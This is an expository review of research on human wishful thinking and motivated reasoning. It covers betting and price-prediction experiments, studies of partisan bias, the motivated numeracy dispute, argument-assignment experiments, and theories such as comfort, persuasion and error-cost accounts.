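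The finding about probabilities is weak evidence about harder judgements, because people who know what is in the pack can read off the answer. In five experiments on contests, where people had to estimate the chances themselves, wanting an outcome raised their estimates of its likelihood by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, but the results varied widely. When Price put people into two darts teams at random, each team rated its own players' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did. Klein offered people $15 if a particular competitor won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. The offer made them more optimistic only if they first learned that the competitor had won the opening round, which fits Kunda's view that people need some justification for believing what they want. But in an experiment that Krizan and Windschitl ran themselves, people overestimated their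 teammate's chances on easy trivia topics and underestimated them on hard ones, with no bias overall.

### Farmers and bakers

In *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011), 145 Oxford students looked at charts of what they believed were wheat prices and predicted a later price. Students assigned to be "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, while "Bakers" earned more if it turned out low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy. On a scale from £4,000 to £16,000, the Farmers' predictions averaged £452 higher than the Bakers', excluding 13 students who admitted that they hadn't always given their best guess. The gap was £390 with those students included.

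The gap was £635 on the six charts that students felt least sure about and £269 on the other six. Mayraz has a model that predicts this difference. A wish multiplies the probability of each possible price by a factor that grows with what the person would earn at that price. If the person's beliefs follow a bell curve, the price they expect moves by:

**shift = ψ × stake × variance**

Here ψ (psi) measures how prone the person is to wishful thinking, the stake is how much their earnings depend on the price, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation of their beliefs. Suppose a Farmer's standard deviation is £1,000, and wishful thinking raises the price she expects by £226. If better information halves the standard deviation, the increase falls to a quarter of that, or about £57.

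Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a modified version online with 181 people and got the opposite result. The Bakers' predictions averaged $427 higher than the Farmers'. Participants may have been insuring themselves. A Farmer who predicts a low price gets the accuracy bonus if the price is low and good money for the wheat if it is high. Consistent with this, only Farmers who were comfortable with risk made optimistic predictions. But the paper mentions no payment that depended on the price. If there wasn't one, participants had little reason to wish for a high or low price, or to insure against either. Huseynov and colleagues also used different charts and a different accuracy bonus, so it is hard to say what caused the reversal.

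In an experiment Kai Barron reported in 2021, people saw balls drawn from one of two urns and tried to work out which urn it was. Some would get £10 if it was one urn but only 10p if it was the other. According to Qiao, people in this experiment followed Bayes' rule fairly well on average and did not give good news significantly more weight than bad. Qiao's own urn experiment, with much smaller sums, found an average shift of 1.7 percentage points. Wishful thinking therefore seems weak or absent when people receive clear evidence and can only gain money.

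### Shocks and losses

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) studied outcomes that people dread. They ran five experiments with 1,714 people in total.

In the first experiment, a striped pattern appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and participants had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, they learned which direction was dangerous. If the pattern tilted that way, they had a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds; otherwise they were safe. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and they could earn money for being right, so they had reason to report what they saw.

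The researchers measured wishful thinking as a difference in accuracy:

**bias = accuracy on safe patterns − accuracy on dangerous patterns**

People who find the task hard will make mistakes on both kinds of pattern, so the difference in their accuracy will be near zero. People who lean towards the comforting answer will do better on safe patterns than on dangerous ones. The dangerous direction changed during the experiment, so the effect of a habit of answering "left" would cancel out.

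The later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. In the third, people saw eight patterns one after another and judged which way the patterns tended to tilt. In the fourth, they judged whether most of 100 dots were red or blue.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | What people feared or hoped for | Bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | One tilted pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
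| 2 | 221 | One tilted pattern | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Eight tilted patterns | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Red and blue dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, loss version | 300 | One tilted pattern | Losing 50p | about 14 |
| 5, gain version | 300 | One tilted pattern | Gaining 50p | about −5 |

Averaged over everyone in the first four experiments, people were right about 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones.

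A difference like this could arise without anyone holding a false belief. Suppose a woman recognises half of the patterns and has no idea about the rest. If she splits her guesses evenly between "safe" and "dangerous", she will be right about 75% of each kind. If she instead guesses "safe" 60% of the time, she will be right about 80% of the safe patterns and 70% of the dangerous ones, but her overall accuracy will still be 75%. Like the people who predicted the card they wanted, she would be using her preference only to break ties.

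The first experiment provides some evidence against this explanation because participants also stated how confident they were. Someone with no idea should say 50% whichever answer they give, so a habit of breaking ties would not affect this measure. But the bias appeared here too, with participants putting the chance that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6% on average, when it was really 50%. This is a real change in belief, but it is small and based on only 60 people. The larger differences in the other experiments come from either-or answers, so ties could account for part of them.

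Fear might also have distracted people and made them careless. They should then have done best when there was no threat, but their accuracy in those trials was between their accuracy on safe and dangerous patterns. Or people might have felt, superstitiously, that saying "dangerous" would bring on the loss. When the researchers asked what caused the losses, 81% correctly said their own answers played no part. These people showed a bias of 8.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

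In all four of the first experiments, as in Mayraz's, people were more biased when the evidence was less clear. With electric shocks, the bias was about 2 points for the easiest patterns and 8 for the hardest.

People differed fairly consistently in how biased they were. Their bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half. Some people consistently leaned towards the answer they feared.

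### Why losses differed from gains

The fifth experiment compared losses with gains of the same size. One group started with £16 and lost 50p each time the loss pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50p each time the gain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish the 32 trials with about £8, plus a possible bonus for accuracy. The first group leaned towards the answer they wanted by about 14 points, while the second leaned away from theirs by about 5.

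Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the second group was insuring itself, as the Farmers may have been. People who correctly said they hadn't seen a gain pattern could still win the accuracy bonus, even without the gain. The pessimism was small and no longer statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, which supports this explanation. The same motive should have made the first group more willing to say they had seen a loss pattern, so it can't explain their optimism.

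Most earlier laboratory experiments had offered people gains, which may be why they found so little wishful thinking. But it is less certain that anxiety causes the difference. In the second experiment, raising the loss from 10p to £5 made people report more anxiety, but the bias grew by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. People who reported more anxiety were also somewhat more biased, though in the main analysis that link was not quite statistically significant.

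### Paying people to be right

If people believe comforting things partly because mistakes have few consequences, a larger reward for accuracy should reduce the bias. Engelmann and colleagues made the bonus 20 times larger in some trials of the first experiment, 80 times in the second and 200 times in the third and fourth.

In the first three experiments, the larger bonus had no clear effect on accuracy or bias. In the second experiment, the bias was 16.6 points when people could win 10p for a correct answer and 17.0 when they could win £8. People did care about the money, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder when the bonus was larger. But the pattern had already disappeared from the screen, so concentrating harder could not help them see it again.

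The dots were different because people had up to 40 seconds to look at them and could count them. Even so, the larger bonus did not clearly reduce the bias across all participants, though it did among the 38% who said they had sometimes counted. The 9% who said they had always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias with either bonus. The 53% who said they had never counted were right 73% of the time, and the larger bonus didn't make them less biased.

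The conclusion that rewards help when effort can make the evidence clearer therefore rests on people who identified themselves afterwards as having counted the dots, and who may differ from others in many ways. Still, the conclusion fits the repeated finding that clearer evidence reduces the bias. Huseynov and colleagues also found that cattle producers were too optimistic about bull prices, but the bias disappeared when they received more information about the animals.

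Most other studies found that money alone did little to reduce wishful thinking. Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2012 that offering American football fans up to $50 for an accurate prediction did not correct their optimism about their own team. When Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5, the gap between Farmers and Bakers did not shrink. In the card games, the odds ratio was 2.09 with incentives for accuracy and 2.31 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

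A fan can't look up the result of a game that hasn't happened, and thinking harder about it may only produce more reasons for optimism. Massey et al. (2011) similarly argued that experience can help people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones but also gives them more material to justify the prediction they prefer. By contrast, payment did reduce the bias in Zimmermann's memory experiment, where people had already received the bad feedback and only had to recall it.

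Investors with a lot at stake have a reason to buy better information, which should leave less room for wishful thinking. But as Mayraz points out, informed experts often disagree about markets, politics and war, so much uncertainty may remain however much people spend on information.

### The dispute over life events

In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan asked people to estimate their own chances of misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease. They then told people the average rate and asked for a new estimate. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. The researchers concluded that people accept good news about their future more readily than bad news.

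Punit Shah and colleagues replied in 2016 that people who follow Bayes' rule could produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman thinks 20% of people get a certain disease, but puts her own risk at 10% because she has never smoked. She then learns that the average is really 15%. If not smoking still makes the same difference to her odds, she should lower her estimate to about 7%. But the study would class the 15% figure as bad news because it is above her first estimate of 10%, and she would seem to have ignored it.

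The opposite mistake can occur with someone who thinks their risk is above average. A man who thinks the average is 20% and his own risk is 30% should raise his estimate to about 36% when he learns that the average is 25%. This would count as good news in the study, because 25% is below his own estimate. If more people think they are safer than average than think they are at higher risk, the two mistakes will not cancel out, and a group that treats all news fairly will look optimistic.

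Neil Garrett and Sharot answered in 2017 that the bias had held up in three further tests. But in 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues, including Shah, applied the same kind of method to events that people neither wanted nor feared, and still found an asymmetry, which wishful thinking cannot explain. Researchers could still show that people favour good news by finding a larger asymmetry for feared events than for neutral ones of similar frequency. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much of the original result came from wishful thinking.

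### News about one's own ability

Most people want to be intelligent even if they aren't paid for it. Researchers can't assign intelligence at random, but they can give people partly random information about it, as Bolte and Fan did with their reports on a test. Before and after each report, participants usually state the probability that they scored in the top half.

To measure how people respond, researchers often add two weights to Bayes' rule:

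**log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio**

The weights δ (delta) and β (beta) measure how much people rely on what they already believed and on the new report, respectively. Both equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. Researchers estimate β separately for good and bad news. Bolte and Fan, for example, estimated it at 64% for good news and 62% for bad news.

If the two values of β differ, the bias can grow as reports accumulate. Suppose someone gives good reports a weight of 0.8 and bad ones 0.5, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule. If they start out 50% sure of a favorable claim and receive five good and five bad reports, each 75% accurate, they end up 84% sure, when they should still be at 50%.

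David Eil and Justin Rao reported in 2011 that people followed Bayes' rule fairly closely when they received good news about their intelligence or looks, but responded weakly and erratically to bad news. In a 2022 study, Markus Möbius and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to good news about their test scores than to bad news.

Later experiments gave conflicting results. According to Qiao's review, some found no asymmetry, and others found that people responded more strongly to bad news than to good. Coutts (2017), in *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, compared news about people themselves, news about money and neutral news, and found that people handled all three in much the same way. As with the life events, an asymmetry that also appears with neutral news can't come from a wish. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018) also found that people who favoured good news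 in one task did not reliably do so in two others. Favouring good news may not be a stable trait, but the study had few observations per person and could have missed one.

In 2022, Christoph Drobner proposed that earlier experiments may have produced conflicting results partly because some participants expected to see their scores and others didn't. In his experiment, people favoured good news about themselves when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, but treated good and bad news alike when they expected to learn it immediately. An inflated belief offers little comfort to someone who will see their real score in a few minutes, and it makes the disappointment worse.

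The explanation doesn't extend easily to other kinds of wishful thinking. Football fans learn the result of every game yet stay optimistic, and the people in the shock experiment knew they might get a shock within seconds. Perhaps a prompt answer discourages flattering beliefs about oneself more than hopeful beliefs about events, but nobody seems to have tested both in one experiment.

The effect of unclear evidence is also uncertain here. Hu and Papadokonstantaki reported in 2025 that people favoured good news about themselves most when they knew how accurate it was, and not at all when its accuracy was ambiguous. This seems to contradict the results on tilted patterns and wheat prices, but a clear report of unknown reliability differs from a blurry picture. People may ignore such a report, whether its news is good or bad.

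Researchers may also misjudge what people believe about themselves. A common method lets participants choose between a bet on their own performance and a bet on a random device with known odds. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* gives the example of a woman who thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half, but would still rather bet on herself than on a device that pays out 70% of the time. She may like having some control over the result. The method would record her as overconfident even though she still believes her chance is 60%. This is a bigger problem for measuring overconfidence than for comparing responses to good and bad news, because a liking for control would raise her answers both before and after the news.

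## Political loyalty and the effect of arguing for a side

Democrats think the average Republican is much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans think the reverse. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports this from a survey of 951 American visitors to a website. It also combines the results of 51 experiments, with 18,815 participants, to see whether either side is right.

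### The same information with a different party attached

Ditto and colleagues counted it as bias when people rated otherwise identical information more favourably because it suited their politics. Researchers varied the content of the information in 24 of the experiments, as in the 1979 study of capital punishment, and its source in the other 27. For example, in an experiment Cohen published in 2003, Democrats and Republicans both liked a welfare policy better when they thought their own party in Congress supported it.

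The average correlation between seeing the welcome version and giving a better rating was 0.245, equivalent to a gap of about half a standard deviation. If we picked one person who saw the welcome version and one who saw the unwelcome version, the first would give the higher rating roughly 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the version made no difference.

The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But results varied widely between experiments. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true correlation ranges from about zero in some settings to 0.49 in others, and that liberals are somewhat more biased in some settings and conservatives in others. They tested five possible reasons for this variation, including the topic and the type of participant, and none explained it.

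The average may also be too high. The nine unpublished studies had an average correlation of 0.139, compared with 0.266 for the published ones. However, a statistical test showed no sign that small studies with weak results were missing.

### Whether the gap is really bias

Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed these conclusions in *False Equivalence* (2019). They argued that the researchers who ran the 51 experiments had chosen their topics and methods for other purposes, and that these choices tended to hide differences between liberals and conservatives. In their view, other research suggests that liberals reason better.

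Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that the experiments covered many of the most divisive topics in American politics, and that a fair comparison has to give both sides a similar motive to be biased. Both points are reasonable, but nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of political topics. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that both sides have this bias, but weaker evidence that they have it to the same degree. It also does not show that their beliefs are equally accurate, since one side could have better sources.

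Baron and Jost's more basic objection was that the experiments don't show irrational bias, because people can reasonably judge new information by what they already believe. Ditto replied that the meta-analysis included only experiments in which participants rated the information itself, and left out those that measured only their general attitudes after reading it. Under Bayes' rule, evidence isn't weaker just because it contradicts a prior belief.

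That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a prior belief can also reasonably affect how sound a study seems, as Maria's did with the study of herbal tea. And supporters have some reason to trust their party's endorsement of a policy.

Ditto gives three examples that are harder to explain this way. People judged whether an unclear mark on a ballot was a valid vote, how wrong a dirty campaign trick was, or whether protesters in a video were intimidating people. Expecting the other party to play more dirty tricks, even reasonably, is no reason to think the same trick is worse when that party plays it. The correlations were 0.19 for the trick and 0.37 for the protest. For the ballots it was only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 100 people.

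Ditto also surveyed 401 Americans, and more than 90% considered each pattern they read about to be bias. This shows that "bias" has its ordinary meaning in the meta-analysis, but it doesn't settle whether the pattern is irrational, since most people would probably call Maria biased too.

A better approach is to create the loyalty in the laboratory. *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tyler Hubeny and colleagues gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and randomly put them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. People then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". Team members accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that flattered the other.

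Because people were assigned to teams at random, the two teams should have had similar knowledge of Spain and Greece. The result is good evidence that loyalty alone can make people accept a claim on less evidence. But the answers were either true or false, so people who didn't know may have guessed in their team's favour, as people did when they predicted the card they wanted.

A later review, *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment* (Ditto, Celniker and colleagues, 2024), concludes that both wishes and ordinary thinking contribute to partisan bias. It recommends measuring what predicts the bias and how it works, and spending less effort on whether it is irrational.

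### Whether skilled reasoners are more partisan

One might expect people who are good with numbers to agree more about statistics, whatever their politics. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, reported the opposite. They showed people a table of invented results and asked which conclusion it supported. Some people learned that the numbers came from a test of a skin cream for rashes. Others learned that they came from a study of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns:

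| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Participants didn't see the last column, which shows that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban. The top row alone shows that crime rose in most cities with a ban, and the first column alone shows that it rose in more cities with a ban than without one. Relying on either one wrongly suggests that the ban was harmful. Kahan and colleagues also made a version with the column headings swapped. In that version, crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban, but the same shortcuts suggested that the ban had worked.

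People with better number skills were more often right about the skin cream. On gun control, people's answers depended on their politics, and Kahan and colleagues found that the two sides differed most among those with the best number skills. They concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively, to protect beliefs that mark them as members of their political group.

The finding has not replicated well. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) lists five later studies that failed to find it, including a preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021. A few other studies have found similar effects, and Kahan and Peters argued in 2017 that early reports of failure were exaggerated. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro and colleagues tested a large American sample on six divisive issues, taking into account concerns about the earlier replications.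 People again did better when the correct answer suited their politics, but this bias was not stronger among the most numerate.

The original evidence was also limited. Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis lists 397 participants for the gun control part, or about 100 for each combination of political side and table, and only a fraction of each group can have been highly numerate.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also argue that the effect wouldn't show motivated reasoning even if it were real. Suppose a supporter of gun control sees the table above. At first glance the ban seems to have failed, so she does the arithmetic and finds that it worked. When the headings are swapped, the ban seems to have worked at first glance, so she stops there and gets the answer wrong. Numerate supporters would do especially well on the first table because they calculate correctly, but lose that advantage on the second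 because they don't calculate. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as giving evidence the wrong weight to suit a goal. The supporter has a motive to reason, but whenever she reasons, she gives the evidence its proper weight.

Whether this counts as motivated reasoning depends on the definition. In the sense used here, it includes checking evidence unevenly because of a wish. The woman with the blood test does this when she repeats only the bad results, though she too reads each result correctly. The stronger part of the argument is that the experiment can't show that a wish was responsible. A supporter might check a result because it surprises her, or because she knows of studies that found the opposite. Numerate people may also be better informed, which would give them more reason to doubt a surprising result.

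More recent evidence suggests that ability improves accuracy without removing the bias. For *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (2026), Cefala, Kartal and colleagues gave a 16-question news quiz to 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. One British question was whether Muslims make up more than 20% of the population. They don't, so the correct answer is unwelcome to someone who opposes immigration.

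People chose the correct answer 40.5% of the time when it conflicted with their opinions, and 18 percentage points more often when it agreed with them. Each extra point on a 12-point reasoning test was associated with a rise in accuracy of about 1.1 percentage points for unwelcome answers and 1.2 for welcome ones. People who scored higher therefore answered more questions correctly, but the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers was about as wide for them as for anyone else.

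With each step up a five-step education scale, the gap grew by about 4 points on science and public health but shrank by 4.5 points on immigration. Cefala and colleagues suggest that educated people's views on science are a bigger part of their identity. However, each topic had at most two questions with a welcome answer and two with an unwelcome one, so the differences between topics may come from the particular questions.

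We also can't attribute the whole 18-point gap to wishes. Someone may oppose immigration partly because he believes the Muslim share of the population is very high, in which case the factual mistake came before the opinion. In a second round, participants saw, for each answer, a report that was right 75% of the time. They changed only 31% of the answers that the report contradicted, and were 3.6 points less likely to make a change that went against their opinions. Wishes could explain this difference, but so could greater confidence in the answers that fitted what they already believed.

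### Why the order of information shouldn't matter

Researchers can more easily separate the effects of wishes and prior beliefs by giving people the same information in different orders. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a ballot measure is good. Her party's endorsement should double the odds, and a serious objection should divide them by three.

| What she learns first | After the first piece | After both |
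|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 67% | 40% |
| Objection | 25% | 40% |

She ends at 40% either way, because multiplying the odds by two and dividing them by three gives the same result in either order. The order still doesn't matter if the endorsement changes what the objection means, as long as she reinterprets the objection once she knows about the endorsement.

A wish can make the order of the endorsement and the objection matter. If she knows that her party supports the measure before she reads the objection, she may dismiss it immediately and stay at 67%. If she reads the objection first, she doesn't yet know that it is unwelcome, so she takes it into account. She could still dismiss it later, but people seldom reconsider everything they have read. If partisan wishes affect how people read arguments, an endorsement should have a larger effect when it comes first.

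### Learning the party's position

Little and Nunnari tested this with 1,500 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and six real state ballot measures. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could choose which politicians to mention without deceiving anyone. One measure, from Colorado in 2024, would have introduced ranked-choice voting, where voters list candidates in order of preference. Some participants saw two Democrats who supported it and two Republicans who opposed it, while others saw the reverse.

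Participants also read one short argument for or against the measure, either before or after the endorsements. At the start and at the end, they gave the probability that they would vote for it.

Several results resembled the usual evidence of partisan bias, but prior beliefs alone could produce all of them. People rated an argument about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale if it agreed with their initial view. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other party raised their support by about 12 points. This was more than twice the effect of reading an argument in favour rather than one against.

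The order made no clear difference. In the main analysis, the effect of the endorsements was 0.8 points smaller when they came first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was similar for both parties and for people with strong and weak party loyalties. People who saw the endorsements first were also not clearly better at remembering arguments that suited their party.

Little and Nunnari consider this strong evidence against motivated reasoning in this setting, since their data rule out an order effect of more than about 1 point. But even a severe bias would have produced only a small order effect. When the argument came before the endorsements, reading one in favour rather than one against changed support by only about 4 points. If everyone who saw the endorsements first had ignored arguments that didn't suit their party, the effect of the endorsements would have grown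 by about 2 points, because only half of the arguments were unwelcome. The experiment therefore rules out that people ignored most unwelcome arguments, but they could have ignored a third of them.

The measures were also unfamiliar and had no strong link to either party. Loyalty might have a greater effect on how people read arguments about abortion, but suitable endorsements from both parties would be hard to find, and people would already know where their party stands.

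### Having to argue

For their second study, Little and Nunnari recruited another 1,500 Americans and used three of the same measures, this time without mentioning parties. Everyone knew from the start that they would write an argument, but a random draw decided whether it would be for or against the measure. Participants learned their side before reading four short pieces of information half of the time, and otherwise afterwards. They could earn a bonus if their argument was more persuasive than someone else's.

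Being told to argue for a measure is no evidence that it is good, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not have changed anyone's final view. But it did:

| What the researchers varied | Effect on support if learned last | Effect if learned first |
|---|---|---|
| Own party's endorsement rather than the other party's | 12.5 points | 11.7 points |
| Arguing for the measure rather than against it | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |

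People who learned their side last read everything before they knew which side they would defend, so their 7 points must have come from learning their side and writing the argument. Similarly, in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, people's opinion of a dull task moved towards the praise they had given it. The extra 4.7 points among people who learned their side first are the effect of the order, and are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

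Some participants may have reported more support than they felt, to seem consistent with what they had just written. But the effects also appeared, at about half the size, when people could earn money for correctly estimating how many others would support the measure.

Biased reading accounts for only part of the order effect. Participants gave their views after each piece of information, and among those who knew their side, the gap between supporters and opponents grew by about 2 points between the first piece and the fourth, nearly half of the order effect. People who knew their side while reading were also somewhat more likely to use a helpful piece of information in their argument. Both findings come from analyses that Little and Nunnari had not specified in advance. In the memory test they had planned, people who knew their side were not clearly better at remembering information that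 helped it.

The rest of the order effect may arise because people who learned their assigned side early had two chances to lean towards it, first when they learned it and again while writing. Those who learned their side late had to do both at once.

Other experiments that assign people a side have found similar effects. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had people play the plaintiff or the defendant in a legal dispute. Participants' views of a fair settlement favoured their own side more if they learned their role before reading about the case. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied two international debating competitions, where debaters don't choose their side, and found that debaters' beliefs moved towards the side they had to argue. These debaters were experienced and competing in a real contest, so the effect isn't limited to people writing a paragraph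 for a small bonus.

It is less clear that a wish changes how people who argue for a side weigh evidence. A debater wants to win and may not care whether the motion is true. To win, she has to look for points that support her side, and she may come to believe in that side because she knows those points best. Little and Nunnari cite a 2025 study by Yunhao Zhang and David Rand in which paying people to attend to certain information affected their beliefs about as much as giving them a side to argue. If attention explains most of the effect, the debater's mistake is that she doesn't allow for having studied one side more closely. Her mistake still begins with a goal other than accuracy, but an accountant who spends a month studying one company's strengths could make the same mistake.

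### Biased voters or biased advocates

Much of the research on political bias assumes that bias is common among ordinary voters. Little and Nunnari suggest that it may be worse among politicians, activists and others who spend their time defending a side. These people may care more about accuracy than most voters do, but they also have more reason to want their side to be right.

The contrast between the two studies only partly supports this suggestion. Little and Nunnari ran the studies separately, so they didn't randomly assign people to argue or only read. The second study also left room for a larger order effect. Going from entirely negative to entirely positive information changed support by about 10 points, so ignoring everything unwelcome could have produced an order effect of about 5 points, compared with 2 in the first study. A better test would give everyone the same information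 and randomly choose who has to argue.

Voters can also be biased without arguing. Hubeny's teams had no position to defend. Neither did the people in Thaler's experiment, but they trusted messages slightly more when the messages suited their party. The meta-analysis found larger effects, but these probably include a good deal of reasonable reliance on prior beliefs. The evidence suggests that a mild bias is common among voters and that having to argue can add to it.

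There is very little direct evidence on politicians. One of the 51 experiments in the meta-analysis studied American mayors and found a correlation of 0.39, above the overall average, but it had only 30 participants. Unlike the people in these experiments, politicians usually choose which side to defend. They may have been more biased than other people before they had to argue, or they may have chosen their side because they knew more about it.

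## Why people might reason towards what they want

Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations of what people might gain from motivated reasoning, and each predicts the strongest bias in a different situation. A debater who comes to believe in her side may argue for it more convincingly. The woman with the blood test has nobody to convince, so if she gains anything from believing she is healthy, it is probably comfort.

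| Explanation | Why people end up biased | When the bias should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | A hopeful belief feels good or keeps them trying | The truth is frightening and mistakes cost little |
| Persuasion | Believing a claim helps them convince others | They expect to have to convince somebody |
| Cost of mistakes | They guard against the error they can least afford | One error is much worse than the other, even if avoiding it means believing bad news |
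| Feelings as evidence | They treat their feelings as information | Pursuing a goal feels better than they expected |
| Discomfort | Their actions conflict with their opinions | They have freely acted against their own opinion |

More than one explanation could be right, since the same belief can comfort someone and also help them win an argument.

### Comfort and its price

In 2005 the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed that people hold the beliefs that best balance comfort against accuracy. A hopeful belief makes someone happier while they wait for the outcome, but it also leads to worse decisions.

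In a simplified version, comfort rises steadily with the probability a person gives to a good outcome, while the cost of error rises with the square of the distance from the true probability. The best belief is then:

**belief = true probability + comfort ÷ cost of error**

If the true probability is 0.3, the comfort is 0.1 and the penalty for error is 1, the person will believe it is 0.4. If the penalty doubles, the belief falls to 0.35.

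In this model, a little optimism always leaves a person better off, because small errors do so little harm. If the harm is half the squared error, raising a belief from an accurate 0.3 to 0.31 adds 0.001 of comfort and does only 0.00005 of harm. The theory fits the people at risk of Huntington's disease who declined the test and planned as if they were healthy.

The theory is less able to explain why higher stakes often make little difference. If the penalty for error were 80 times as large, the shift in the example should fall from 10 percentage points to about 0.1. But when Engelmann and colleagues made the bonus for accuracy 80 times larger, the bias stayed about the same. Larger bonuses seemed to reduce the bias only when effort could make the evidence clearer.

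The simple model doesn't explain why clearer evidence should be necessary. It assumes that the person has access to the true 0.3 and could return to it whenever optimism became too harmful. People who had glimpsed a striped pattern may have had no accurate estimate to return to, unlike the people in Zimmermann's memory experiment, where payment did help. Comfort may therefore explain the direction of people's errors, but people don't seem to adjust the size of those errors freely to suit the stakes.

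Other economists think optimism gives people more than comfort. According to Batmanov and Grigoryeva's summary, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in a 2016 paper that beliefs can meet needs such as hope, self-confidence and moral self-esteem. Bénabou and Tirole had also argued in 2002 that confidence can help people who give up too easily.

Overconfidence can help people persevere when they undervalue future benefits. Suppose passing a course is worth 100 to a student, she has a 50% chance of passing if she studies, and studying is worth the effort only if the expected benefit is more than 30. She should study, since the expected benefit is 50. But when the time comes, she counts future benefits at only half their value, so the benefit seems to be 25 and she gives up. If she thought her chance was 70%, the benefit would seem to be 35 and she would carry on. But if her real chance were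 only 20%, the same confidence would make her waste her time. This argument applies only to outcomes that depend on a person's own effort, so it can't explain wishful thinking about electric shocks.

### Persuading other people

The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, describes two advantages of self-deception. People who believe what they say don't have to hide a lie, which conscious liars may fail to do. And if the truth comes out, others tend to punish an honest mistake less harshly than a lie.

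People might believe what comforts them or what helps them persuade others, and these two explanations sometimes predict opposite biases. A man claiming compensation for a back injury would be happier if he thought the injury was minor, but he will make a better case if he thinks it is serious.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the persuasion theory in an experiment published in 2019. People took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those people became more confident about their results than the rest. Both groups had the same reason to find a high score comforting, so comfort alone can't explain the difference. The researchers also gave people partly random feedback, and those who became more confident because of it were more persuasive. In other experiments, people randomly assigned a side to argue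 also shifted their beliefs towards that side.

These results show that expecting to persuade others can change what people believe, but not that self-deception evolved for that purpose. They also don't explain why people leaned towards comforting answers about the striped patterns, where they had nobody to persuade. A tendency that evolved for dealing with other people might persist when someone is alone, but then finding the bias in private would no longer count against the theory.

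In 2011 Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument. On their account, people give reasons to convince others, and examine other people's reasons to avoid being misled. If they are right, we would expect people to check their own arguments less carefully than everyone else's.

Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, tested this in 2016. They asked people to solve reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers, then to judge arguments supposedly given by other people. One of these was the participant's own. Among participants who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They did so more often when their original answer was wrong, which shows they could find flaws they had missed or ignored before.

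This is good evidence that people check their own arguments less strictly, but the participants had no reason to wish for any particular answer. Mercier and Sperber's theory mainly predicts that people will defend what they already think, even when they wish it were false. For example, the man convinced he has heart disease should be good at arguing that he has it. The theory explains confirmation bias better than wishful thinking, and Rigoli lists Mercier and Sperber among those who doubt that motivation matters much.

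### Guarding against the worse mistake

James Friedrich in 1993, and Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman in 1996, suggested that people test their beliefs in whatever way best protects them from costly errors. If someone accepts a claim whenever that has the lower expected cost, their acceptance bar is:

**bar = cost of wrongly accepting ÷ (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)**

Suppose a shop accuses a woman's son of theft. For her, wrongly believing him guilty would be nine times as bad as wrongly believing him innocent, so she needs to be more than 90% sure before she accepts his guilt. For the shop's security manager, wrongly believing him innocent would be nine times as bad as wrongly believing him guilty, so the manager only needs to be more than 10% sure. If the evidence makes guilt 50% likely, the mother will believe her son is innocent and the manager will believe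 he is guilty.

Alfred Mele used this account to explain why some people deceive themselves into believing what they *don't* want to be true. A jealous husband may conclude on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair. He hates the idea, and it is hard to see how believing it comforts him, but he may dread being fooled even more.

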